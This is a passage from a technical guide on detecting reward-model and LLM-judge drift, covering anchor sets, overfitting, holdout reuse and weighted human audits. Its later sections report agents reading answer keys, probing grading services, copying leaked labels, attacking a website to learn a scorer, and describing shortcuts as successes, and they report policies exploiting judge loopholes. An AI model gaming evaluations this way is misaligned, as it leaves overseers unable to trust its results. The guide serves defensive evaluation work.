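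Li's experiments also suggest that a few dozen items are too few to detect subtle changes. The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash moved average scores by at most 0.072. With 50 anchor items, and one rescored for every 20 new outputs, Li's monitor detected the switch in 4 of 60 simulated runs. With 200 items, and one rescored for every five new outputs, it detected the switch in all 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 on a second dataset. The monitor also rescored items four times as often with the larger set, so the set's size doesn't account for the whole improvement.

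### A judge trained on its own checker's scores

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used an anchor set to decide when to stop training a judge that supplied its own reward. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, reads a task, a response and a rubric, then writes its reasoning and a yes-or-no verdict on each rule. A copy of the same model, called the checker, scores this evaluation from 0 to 4. That score is the only reward, and human labels are not used to compute it. After every training step, the checker receives the judge's new weights.

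In an earlier design, the checker also answered yes or no to each rule, and the model learned to raise its reward by saying yes more often. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while accuracy on the anchor set of labelled examples stayed at 73%. When the checker gave only a single score from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%. Because the reward rose in both runs, only accuracy on the anchor set distinguished the two.

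The anchor set had 100 prompts, 20 from each of five subject areas, with about 250 rules chosen because they were hard. Language models proposed the labels and people verified them. This is cheaper than labelling from scratch but may leave some of the models' mistakes uncorrected. Every 10 steps, the judge evaluated each prompt four times and the checker scored the results.

The stored labels could be used to grade the checker as well as the judge. Let A be the share of rules that the judge decides correctly. For one evaluation, let S be the checker's score and U the score it should have given, which Liu and colleagues define as four times the share of correct verdicts. The checker's normalised error, e, is the average of |S − U|/4 over evaluations.

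Training responds mainly to differences between scores, so Liu and colleagues bound the error in a difference. For two evaluations i and j of the same prompt, the triangle inequality gives

|(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) − (Uᵢ − Uⱼ)|/4 ≤ |Sᵢ − Uᵢ|/4 + |Sⱼ − Uⱼ|/4

On average the right-hand side is 2e, so the expected error in a score difference is at most 2e. Liu and colleagues add the judge's own error rate, 1 − A, to get a total that can't exceed 3. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives their validity index:

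V = 1 − [(1 − A) + 2e]/3 = (A + 2(1 − e))/3

The bound explains the weight of 2, but it doesn't require adding the judge's error to the checker's; that was a design choice. The bound is loose. A checker that gives every evaluation one point too many has an e of 0.25, although the differences between its scores are correct. But if the correct scores are 2.5 and 3.5 and the checker gives 3 to both, e is only 0.125, although the checker fails to rank one above the other. U also ignores the quality of the written reasoning, which the checker is instructed to consider. The exact weight mattered little in practice, since any value between 1.59 and 11.03 put the peak in the same place.

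V peaked at step 130, and Liu and colleagues kept that checkpoint. The table's values of V for the start and step 200 follow from its first two rows.

| | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hard rules | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker's mean error (scale 0–4) | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| Validity index V | about 0.60 | 0.742 | about 0.70 |
| Accuracy on the full rubrics of the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
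| Accuracy against physicians' labels (HealthBench) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

After step 130, accuracy on the hard rules rose from 73.7% to 75.9%, so an engineer who watched only that measure would have kept training. Over the same steps, accuracy on the full rubrics fell from 95.3% to 89.7%, below its level at the start of training. The judge probably got worse at the easier rules that the hard set left out. A panel of language models supplied the full-rubric labels, so that fall alone doesn't prove that the judge agreed less with people. The last two rows of the table, which use human labels, make it much more likely.

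Liu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a checkpoint. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the hard rules, step 180, beat the untrained judge on only two of four outside benchmarks, while the one with the highest V beat it on all four. In a second run, with Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, the same checkpoint had the highest accuracy and the highest V, so the evidence that V is better for choosing checkpoints comes mainly from the first run.

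The set was also small for this purpose. Resampling the 100 prompts gave a 95% confidence interval for V at step 130 of 0.685 to 0.797. The starting value of about 0.60 lies well below that interval, so the improvement is real. The later value of about 0.70 lies inside it, so the interval can't establish that the index declined. A paired test is again better. It resamples the prompts, computes V at both steps on each resample, and measures the spread of the difference. When Liu and colleagues left out a third of the prompts at a time, the peak stayed between steps 130 and 140, which is some reassurance, although the subsets overlap. Picking the highest of many noisy values also biases the estimate of the peak upward, and reusing the same set makes that bias worse.

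Liu and colleagues also trained a judge against a checker frozen at its starting weights. The judge's accuracy on the hard rules peaked at only 62.7% and ended at 61.3%. Freezing the checker didn't prevent drift, because the judge's accuracy on HealthBench fell from 85.0% to 76.0% by the end of the run, a larger fall than with the updated checker. They conclude that the judge and checker have to improve together, but their results with a larger frozen checker weaken that conclusion. With this checker, which has 27 billion parameters, the judge reached 73.1% on the hard rules and ended at 72.4%. That judge did worse on HealthBench, at about 80%, but its correlation with human ratings of summaries ended at 0.459, compared with 0.345 in the main run. The quality of the checker seems to matter at least as much as whether it changes.

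### An earlier accuracy series

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues tracked a self-trained judge against held-out human rankings, using 541 evaluation examples. Their main measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model put in the same order as people did. Accuracy was 65.1% for a model fine-tuned only to follow instructions and 78.7% when the researchers added examples of grading. Two rounds of training on the model's own scores raised it first to 80.4% and then to 81.7%.

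Most of the rise came from the grading examples, which the researchers had filtered for agreement with human rankings. The self-rewarding rounds added 1.7 and 1.3 points. If the evaluation set yields about 500 pairs, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples is about 2.5 points, so by that estimate either gain could be noise. A paired test might detect an improvement, but it requires the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. Rank correlation with human rankings also rose in both rounds, from 0.279 to 0.331 and then 0.349, which makes a real improvement more plausible.

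The improvement may not carry over to weaker models, so a team can't assume that its own judge will improve because a larger one did. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the method with Mistral-7B and tested its judging on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known preferences. The judge picked the preferred answer about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and about 60% when they started from the instruction-tuned version.

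### Changes in the policy's outputs

Scores on an anchor set can't reflect changes in what the policy produces. The pairwise accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' judge rose slightly while the policy's answers more than doubled in length, and no score on the held-out examples could show that increase in length. *PromptOps* (2026) likewise notes that an unchanged judge in deployment can still stop agreeing with people when the cases it evaluates change.

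Suppose a judge accepts 10% of ordinary bad outputs but 60% of bad outputs that cite impressive-looking sources. If 2% of the bad items in the anchor set have such citations, the measured false-positive rate is 11%. The policy then learns to add such citations to half of its bad outputs. The judge now accepts 35% of the policy's bad outputs, but the rate measured on the anchor set is still 11%.

*RECURSE* partly avoided this problem because the model in training was itself a judge. It gave verdicts on a fixed set of responses, so new verdicts could be checked against the stored labels. An agent that writes code or research reports produces new outputs that nobody has labelled.

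Adding newly labelled outputs keeps the set relevant, and Kong and colleagues added about 300 a week during their experiments. But accuracy can then change because the items have changed. The team should keep the original items as a fixed core and report the additions separately. It should also score each addition with the saved starting judge, so that paired comparisons remain possible.

The labels can also go out of date. Li notes that if people's standards change, a growing gap on the anchor set no longer means that the judge has drifted. To check whether standards have changed, the team can ask its current annotators to relabel a few dozen of the original items without seeing the old labels.

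## Overfitting to a reused human-labelled set

An anchor set becomes less reliable with use, even if its labels are sound. The labels never enter the training loss, but engineers use the scores to choose between versions of the judge. When they keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, part of its lead is luck on these particular items, so the choice fits the judge slightly to the set. Choosing a prompt, a rubric or a stopping point by the same score has the same effect. When each new version also depends on how earlier versions scored, statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

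Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, with a true accuracy of 75%, and the anchor set has 100 items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or about 4.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above their true accuracy. The top-scoring checkpoint will therefore appear about 83% accurate, which is 8 points too high.

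Successive checkpoints usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If two typical checkpoints differ in correctness on a share d of the n items, the winner's expected excess is roughly 1.87 × √(d/(2n)). Independent checkpoints would differ on 37.5% of items, which gives the 8 points again. If they differ on 9%, the excess is about 4 points, or less than 2 with 500 items. The peak value of Liu and colleagues' 100-prompt monitor has the same upward bias.

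### Measured gaps

Tuning a judge's prompt is more likely to overfit than choosing among checkpoints, because an engineer can write each version to correct the previous version's errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a prompt tuned on 15 code directories gave exactly the same label as the humans on 80% of them, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. The 15 may also have been easier, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap.

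*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used a larger tuning set of 540 model outputs, which its researchers labelled for faithfulness to their input. They revised a judge prompt on this set, using DeepSeek as the judge, and held back another 108 outputs. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.555 on the tuning set to 0.350 on the held-back outputs. Another judge, Kimi, scored almost the same on both, with 0.712 on the tuning set and 0.711 on the held-back outputs. The prompt had probably overfit to DeepSeek's particular mistakes, though estimates from 108 outputs are noisy.

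In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran two automatic prompt searches on 11 open-weight models, using mathematics and law questions. They reported each winning prompt's score on the same items used to select it. These scores averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value. Part of that gap arises because the reference is a weighted average over the shortlisted prompts, not the score of a single winner.

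Small errors of this kind can still reverse a decision. With random search on the law questions, the winner's score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 15 of 44 cases. The paper's method was correct in 42. It repeatedly splits the items in two, uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. The comparison favours this method because the reference value follows the same weighting rule.

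### Limiting what the team learns

No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to test the standard remedies on the human labels behind a reward model or LLM judge, or to track how quickly such a set becomes unreliable with reuse. The case for these remedies rests on theory and evidence from other fields.

The simplest remedy is a fixed number of looks. If a team fixes k judges before it sees any scores, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than ε:

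P(any error > ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Measuring 20 judges (k) to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 1,300 labelled examples (n). If the team uses earlier scores to choose later judges, k has to count every judge it could have tested under every possible sequence of results. When the team sees exact scores, the number of possible sequences is enormous. If it sees only a yes-or-no answer each of the 20 times it checks, there are about a million. Because n grows with the logarithm of k, it then rises only to 3,500.

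Monitoring for drift needs even fewer labelled items. If the team checks only whether accuracy has fallen below a set level, and stops the run the first time it has, 1,300 items are enough. Training continues only while every check gives the same answer, so the scores never influence which judges the team tests. Each restart after a stop adds at most about 600 items.

Two papers apply the same principle to agents. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gives machine learning research agents one bit per query, which tells them whether a model beat the best so far. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) returns only decisions to agents that revise themselves, and divides the permitted error over all possible decision histories.

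The one-bit rule is a variant of the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed for machine learning competitions. Applied to judges, it works like this:

1. Score the new judge on the anchor set.
2. If its accuracy exceeds the last released figure by more than a step η, release the new accuracy, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, release the old figure again.

The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best judge so far. After t submissions, the chance that the released figure is off by more than ε + η is at most exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1). Because t appears only inside a logarithm, the Ladder is better suited to thousands of submissions than to 20. A team can use it to choose a judge prompt but not to detect drift, because it never reports a fall in accuracy.

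Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the step from the data, as the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by √n. In the earlier example, where 80 of 500 verdicts changed, the step would be about 1.8 points. They tested this version with an attack that submits random answers, keeps those that score well and takes a majority vote. On 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard showed a large false improvement and the Ladder a small one. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two gave nearly the same ranking because little overfitting had occurred, so ordinary use can evidently cause much less overfitting than the worst case.

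The Ladder's guarantee weakens when several users submit in parallel. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so five groups tuning judges on one anchor set should share a single Ladder.

Thresholdout, from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, can report falls as well as rises. It needs a working set that engineers may study freely and a locked set that only the algorithm reads. The team sets a threshold T and a budget B, then follows these steps:

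1. Compute the new judge's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus random noise, report the working-set accuracy.
3. Otherwise, report the locked-set accuracy with noise added, and reduce B by one.
4. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

So engineers learn almost nothing about the locked set until they overfit the working set. With suitable settings, there is a high probability that every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen error of the truth. But for 20 judges and a 5-point error, the proof uses noise of only about 0.007 points, which can hide one item's influence only in a set of millions of items.

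The table shows how many labels each approach needs for 20 looks at 95% confidence. The last two rows come from theorems by Blum and Hardt and by Dwork and colleagues, and the other rows come from Hoeffding's inequality.

| What the team learns at each look | Labels for a 10-point error | Labels for a 5-point error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 20 judges exist | 330 | 1,300 |
| Whether to stop, with no restart | 330 | 1,300 |
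| Yes or no, with any reaction allowed | 880 | 3,500 |
| Exact score, on new items each time | 6,700 in total | 27,000 in total |
| Exact score, on the same items | 8,800 | 41,000 |
| Ladder, best judge only | 33,000 | 270,000 |
| Thresholdout, B = 1 | 1.1 million | 4.5 million |

These are worst-case figures. If the true accuracy is 75%, a normal approximation roughly halves the figures in the first two rows. All the figures assume the items are a random sample of the outputs the team cares about, and they don't cover new kinds of output from the policy.

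Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, that such guarantees are often weaker than those from using new items each time. When they attacked Thresholdout on a set of 5,000 items, the errors they could cause were far smaller than the proven limit. Thresholdout may therefore help a team with a few hundred labels, but it would not give them a useful guarantee.

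Their alternative, Guess and Check, has the engineer submit an estimate and a margin of error, which the algorithm tests against a locked set. Confirming a guess reveals little about the locked set. If a guess fails, the algorithm widens the margins for later guesses. With 2,000 locked items and no earlier failures, the algorithm's tolerance on the twentieth guess would be about 5 points, so it would confirm a claimed accuracy of 80% ± 7 if accuracy on the locked set were within about 2 points of 80%.

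### A final set and rotating items

For most teams, a second set that nobody opens until the end is a better use of labels. Kaggle does this with a private leaderboard, which used 8,400 of the 12,000 test items in the competition Blum and Hardt studied. About 290 labels give a margin of 5 points for one judge chosen beforehand. A team with 1,000 labels might use 400 to tune prompts, 300 to check during the run whether to stop, and 300 for the final check. The final set provides no warning during the run, and if the team dislikes the result and resumes tuning, it needs a new final set.

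Rotating items limits how long each one is reused. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) compares reused benchmarks to computerised exams, which limit how often each question appears. A team could divide 1,000 items into five blocks and replace one block at each refresh. Consecutive versions would then share 800 items, enough for paired comparisons, and no block would influence decisions for more than five periods. Rotation has no guarantee like those in the table unless every evaluation uses new items. The fixed core of original items stays out of the rotation, and the team should score it rarely.

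### Direct leakage

All these limits assume that information about the anchor items leaks only through the scores, but the items can also get into the judge's training data. If a judge with a true accuracy of 75% has memorised 10% of the anchor items, it will score 77.5% on the anchor set. Removing exact copies from the training data isn't enough, because another answer to the same prompt can reveal much of the same information. The team should assign whole prompts either to training or to the anchor set, and keep anchor items out of the examples in the judge's prompt.

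An agent that tunes the judge or selects its checkpoints can also raise the anchor score by reading the human-labelled set. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running GLM-5.2 called the grading service 128 times to find the classification thresholds that scored best on the hidden test data, and a judge still marked the result as valid. One of the agents in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* read the answer key.

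Error messages can leak labels too. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), failure reports printed the expected answers, and the coding agent Codex wrote them into its solution. The paper recommends that reports never include the correct labels, and that each run start from a fresh copy with no earlier logs or test data on disk. Removing the agent's access to this data is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to look.

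Agents with web access can find published answers. *Glasseek* (2026) found signs of this in 11.2% of one search agent's trajectories. Accuracy on those trajectories was 91.6% without safeguards and 46.5% after the researchers filtered searches and results for benchmark names and known leak sources. This amounts to a difference of about 5 points in overall accuracy. Agents can also target the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, concluded that understanding an evaluation's scorer seemed to be the main motive when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, in July 2026.

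An anchor set therefore belongs on a separate machine, behind a service that returns only the permitted answer, limits the number of queries and logs each one.

### Linking a new set to the old one

A refreshed set will rarely be exactly as hard as the one it replaces. A drop from 82% to 75% may mean only that the new items are harder. To link the sets, the team scores both for an overlap period, using the saved starting judge as well as the live judge. In this invented example, each set has 500 items:

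| | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting judge | 82% | 75% |
| Live judge | 84% | 72% |
| Change | +2 points | −3 points |

The starting judge's 7-point gap mostly reflects a difference in difficulty between the two sets, unless the team tuned that judge on the old set. The live judge seems to have improved on the old items and declined on the new ones, which is what overfitting would produce. If 80 verdicts changed on each set, the change in score on each has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The two changes differ by 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, which is reasonable evidence of overfitting but not proof.

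Scoring more checkpoints during the overlap hardly reduces this error, because the items stay the same, but it does show whether the gap between the sets stays constant as the judge changes. A team that has kept the starting judge can link every later set directly to it. Without that judge, the team has to add up the gaps between successive refreshes. With sets of this size, each gap has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and after four refreshes the standard error of their sum is about twice that.

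Only the items should change during the overlap. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) treats regrading saved trajectories with a newer evaluator as a new measurement, and reports that even a correct, announced fix changed a leaderboard's order. In another case, a faulty check misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. The team should therefore check that the starting judge still reproduces its stored verdicts on the old set before scoring the new one.

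## Choosing which trajectories people review

Even a well-kept anchor set contains none of the policy's latest work, so people also have to review some of its new trajectories. A run may produce thousands between two checkpoints, and reviewers can read a few hundred at most. Which ones they should read depends on what the team wants to know. Estimating how often the live judge is wrong requires a sample in which every trajectory had a known chance of selection. A team looking for kinds of failure that nobody has noticed yet should search where failures are most likely, but it can't use the share of bad trajectories it finds there to estimate their share in the whole batch.

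Simple random selection gives an unbiased estimate but finds few rare failures. If one trajectory in 1,000 has a particular fault, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing an example. If a search first narrows the pool so that 1% of its trajectories have the fault, the chance rises to 95%.

The team can review trajectories that the live judge accepts and a frozen judge rejects, but this misses faults that both judges overlook. It can also review the highest-scoring attempts at each prompt, because training reinforces those most. A third option is to search for novelty by having a model convert each trajectory into a list of numbers (an embedding), then reviewing the trajectories farthest from any that people have already read. Most of the unusual trajectories are harmless, but this search doesn't rely on a judge's scores.

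With stratified sampling, one set of reviews can serve both purposes. The team uses any of these signals to divide the batch into groups, then samples at random within each group. It can sample suspicious groups more heavily as long as it records each group's sampling rate and reviews some trajectories from every group, including the one that looks clean.

### Weighting an uneven sample

In a hypothetical example, the live judge has accepted 10,000 trajectories since the last checkpoint, and a frozen judge has flagged (rejected) 500 of them. Reviewers read a random 100 of the flagged trajectories and find 40 bad ones. They also read a random 200 of the 9,500 unflagged trajectories and find 2 bad ones. Pooling the results gives 42 bad out of 300, or 14%. This is far too high an estimate for the whole batch, because flagged trajectories make up a third of the sample but only 5% of the batch.

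Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each reviewed trajectory as 1/π trajectories, where π was its chance of selection. Each reviewed flagged trajectory had a 100/500 chance of selection, so it counts as 5, while each reviewed unflagged one had a 200/9,500 chance, so it counts as 47.5.

estimated bad = 40 × 5 + 2 × 47.5 = 200 + 95 = 295

That is 2.95% of the batch. About a third of the bad trajectories are unflagged, and a team that reviewed only flagged ones would have no estimate of them. The standard error is

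√(500² × 0.4 × 0.6/100 + 9,500² × 0.01 × 0.99/200) ≈ √(600 + 4,467) ≈ 71 trajectories

or about 0.7 percentage points. The unflagged group supplies 88% of the variance. Another 100 reviews would reduce the standard error to 0.69 points if the team spent them on flagged trajectories, and to 0.60 points if it spent them on unflagged ones. Even then, two bad trajectories are very thin evidence. An exact 95% interval for 2 out of 200 runs from 0.1% to 3.6%, so there could be anywhere from about 12 to 340 bad trajectories in the unflagged group.

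The 295 are mistakes among the trajectories the judge accepted. To get the false-positive rate, the team also has to audit some of the rejected ones. If the judge rejected another 2,000 and the team estimates from an audit that 1,600 of those were bad, then the judge accepted 295 of about 1,895 bad trajectories, or 16%.

### Correcting many judge scores with a few human ones

Judge scores can also make an estimate of the average human score more precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that combines many machine predictions with a small set of trusted labels. Let f be the judge's score for an output and Y the human score. If people review a random n of the N outputs, the estimate of the mean human score is

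H ≈ (mean of f over all N outputs) + (mean of Y − f over the n reviewed outputs)

The first term is precise but biased, because the judge makes mistakes. The second estimates the bias and removes it.

In the first section's invented example, the live judge gave a mean score of 0.85 and people gave 0.66. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 outputs and people score 200 of them, averaging 0.19 below the judge. The corrected estimate is 0.85 − 0.19 = 0.66. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for human scores and 0.12 for the differences between human and judge scores, the estimate's standard error is about 0.008. Using the human scores alone, the standard error would be 0.018, and people would have to review about 870 outputs to bring it down to that of the corrected estimate.

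The correction is the gap Jₜ − H that defines reward drift, with its sign reversed. The live judge's scores on unreviewed outputs therefore add nothing to the estimate of the gap. A stronger frozen judge can improve the estimate if the team uses its scores as f, because the differences between its scores and human scores should vary less. The judge's bias can change during training, so the team has to estimate the correction again at every checkpoint.

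Judge scores can make an estimate worse when failures are rare. In the audit example, treating every flagged trajectory as bad and every other one as good would misclassify 395 of the 10,000 trajectories, more than the 295 that are bad. Correcting the flags with 300 random reviews would give a larger standard error than using the reviews alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying f in both terms by a weight λ, chosen from the data. A λ of 0 removes the judge's scores from the estimate. In the example, the best λ is about 0.4.

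| Use of 300 reviews in the audit example | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, flags ignored | 0.98 |
| Random sample, flags used at full weight | 1.14 |
| Random sample, flags used with λ = 0.4 | 0.84 |
| 100 flagged and 200 unflagged | 0.71 |
| 62 flagged and 238 unflagged (the best split) | 0.69 |

Knowing the flags before choosing what to review helps more than using them afterwards, though the exact split hardly matters.

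### Sampling where the judge is likely to be wrong

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend this idea from two groups to a separate selection probability for every item. Their estimate is

(1/N) × Σ [ f + (Y − f) × ξ/π ]

where ξ is 1 if people review the item and 0 if they don't. When π is the same for every item, this reduces to the prediction-powered estimate. The part of the variance that the team can control is the average of (Y − f)²/π, and it is smallest when π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on items of that kind. Nobody knows this size in advance. A team can train a model on past reviews to predict it or, for a yes-or-no judge, use how close the judge's probability is to one half.

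In the paper's experiments, the method needed over 80% fewer labels than a classical estimate. The classical estimate uses no predictions, so part of that reduction comes from the predictions rather than the choice of items.

The estimate becomes unstable if the predicted error is close to zero for an item that the judge gets badly wrong. An accepted trajectory that had a selection probability of 0.001 and turns out to be bad adds 1,000 bad trajectories to the estimate, or 10 percentage points in a batch of 10,000. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the rule with uniform sampling. With a budget of 300 reviews and an equal mix, every trajectory has a selection probability of at least 0.015 and counts as at most 67 trajectories. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also warns that poor uncertainty scores can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals.

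Reward drift is likely to make the judge's uncertainty scores poor, because training rewards outputs that the judge accepts with confidence. In *Who Drifted*, Li used a cheap judge on every item and an expensive one on a sample. One published rule picks items for the expensive judge according to how much evidence of a decline each is expected to add. When the cheap judge overrated the outputs, the rule's predicted gain was zero throughout.

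Choosing items by uncertainty may not help. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran Zrnic and Candès's code on a survey of political opinion and found slightly narrower intervals with uniform sampling than with the equal mix. They then analysed rules that can learn from past items but set the selection probability, p, without using the current item. For these rules, the variance term is the expected squared error divided by p. This term falls as p rises, so a learning rule settles on the highest p that the budget allows. Li cites this as proof that uncertainty-driven sampling is asymptotically no better than a fixed budget for estimating a mean.

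The proof doesn't cover rules that use the current item, which Zrnic and Candès propose. Sfyraki and Wang tested those rules on three real datasets and one synthetic one, and the two approaches gave intervals of similar width. The analysis also caps p at the average budget in every round, so it doesn't cover saving reviews in a quiet period for a suspicious one.

The audit example is consistent with these results because its flag is very informative. In that example, 40% of flagged trajectories are bad, compared with 1% of the rest, and uniform sampling would need about 40% more reviews to match the stratified design. A less informative uncertainty score may not help at all. A sensible default is to divide trajectories into a few strata and sample each at a fixed rate. The team can raise the rate in a stratum where earlier audits found many errors. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the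 team sets each rate before seeing any labels from the sample drawn at that rate.

### Predicting which loophole the policy will find

A team that already knows some of its judge's weaknesses can use them to define strata. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 patterns that fool judges of mathematics answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They define a pattern's exposure as

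exposure = answers per training step × share showing the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on it

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that appears in 0.4% of answers has an exposure of 0.9, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues measured exposure before training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven judges. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12. In six further runs, the researchers chose two patterns whose ranking by exposure differed from their ranking by either false-positive rate or frequency, and exposure predicted the first exploit in all six.

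The policy produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in the data used to fine-tune it beforehand. Their results therefore support using exposure to rank known patterns that already occur, but the ranking can't identify a pattern missing from the list. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three runs, a second pattern had replaced the first by the end of training, though its exposure before training was at most 1.46. The team should recompute exposure at each checkpoint and put the highest-ranked patterns in separate strata.

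Prompt difficulty is another useful basis for strata. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that used hard problems and planted patterns, and in none of the 12 that used easy ones. Training compares attempts at the same prompt, so an accepted attempt gets a larger advantage (the quantity that scales the update) when the judge accepts fewer of the others. If the judge accepts only one of eight attempts, that attempt's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted attempt gets about 0.5. A wrong answer that the judge accepts on a hard prompt can have several times the effect of one on an easy prompt, so accepted answers deserve extra reviews when the judge rejected most attempts at the same prompt.

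### Long agent records

An agent's trajectory can be too long for anyone to read in full. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes HackBench, a benchmark of 169 records of agents doing machine learning research, each with at least one command that cheats. The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, of which one is a cheat. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take about 12 hours. Reading a random tenth of the commands would save most of that time, but would find the cheat only one time in ten.

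Language models can point reviewers to suspicious commands, but not reliably. Li and colleagues asked eight models to list the cheating commands in each record. The best, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it listed were cheats. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures record by record, was 65 out of 100. Every record contained a cheat, so these results don't show how often a model would wrongly flag commands in a record without one.

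Only 41 of the benchmark's records contain cheating that occurred naturally. GPT-5.6 Sol screened for these and people checked the candidates, so the benchmark leaves out any cheating that the screen missed. In the other 128, a model inserted the cheating commands, two models checked the result, and people looked only at cases where the two disagreed. The 73% may therefore be too high for naturally occurring cheating that is hard for models to recognise.

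In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether the agent had cheated in each of 1,258 runs, and agreed on 93.6%. People then labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. After the researchers excluded unclear cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 runs.

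Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, especially ones on which the judges disagreed, so, as they acknowledge, the 76% is not an estimate of the judges' accuracy. Without known selection probabilities, nobody can weight the results back to the full set. The labels are still a warning, because even where the judges agreed with each other, people sided with them in only 18 of 23 cases.

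In Lyu and colleagues' audit of their answer-checking program, the program matched blind human labels on 195 of 200 answers, or 97.5%. Weighting each stratum by its size raised the estimated agreement to 99.7%.

To save time, reviewers can start with the agent's final files, its calls to the scorer and any independently recomputed results, but they also need to read the record of the agent's actions. One BaitBench task had random labels, so an agent could raise its score only by fitting the visible test answers. In all 41 runs of this task that both judges called cheating, the evidence was in that record and not directly visible in the submitted code. Reviewers should use the same procedure in every stratum. If they follow a model's pointers only in flagged trajectories, they may miss more failures in one group than in the other, which would bias the weighted estimate.

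### Reviewer time, blinding and disagreement

Reviews don't all take the same time. If a flagged trajectory takes an hour and an unflagged one half an hour, the audit in the example costs 200 hours. For the most precise estimate, the number of reviews in each stratum should be proportional to

stratum size × standard deviation of the labels / √(time per review)

Splitting the same 200 hours into about 54 flagged and 293 unflagged reviews lowers the standard error from 0.71 to 0.65 points, but reviewers would find about 24 bad trajectories instead of 42. A team that needs bad trajectories to study may reasonably keep the original split.

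Reviewers, like the anchor set's annotators, shouldn't see judge scores. They also shouldn't know a trajectory's stratum or checkpoint, because someone who knows that a trajectory was flagged will look harder for a fault. The team should shuffle the strata and mix in some trajectories from earlier audits, so that a change in the reviewers' strictness doesn't look like drift. Reviewers should also examine the agent's actions before they read its summary. When Prasad and colleagues told agents not to use shortcuts, many still submitted them but described them differently. Among pairs of runs that cheated both with and without the instruction, the share in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% without it to 36.6% with it.

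Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the stratum with the lowest sampling rate. If reviewers wrongly fail 1% of good trajectories, the estimated share of bad ones in the unflagged group rises from 1% to about 2%. Each of the two unflagged failures in the example counts as 47.5 trajectories, so reversing one verdict would lower the estimated total from 295 to about 248. A second reviewer should check every unflagged trajectory that the first one fails. The second reviewer should also read a random sample of those that passed, without knowing the first verdict, because rechecking only the failures can never raise the estimate.

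Some cases will stay unclear after two reviews. Leaving them out, as Prasad and colleagues did, can bias an estimate if unclear cases are more often bad than the rest. The team can instead compute the estimate twice, once counting every unclear case as bad and once counting every one as good. With one unclear case in the unflagged group, the estimate would range from 295 to about 343 bad trajectories.

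## Mixing in tasks with checkable answers

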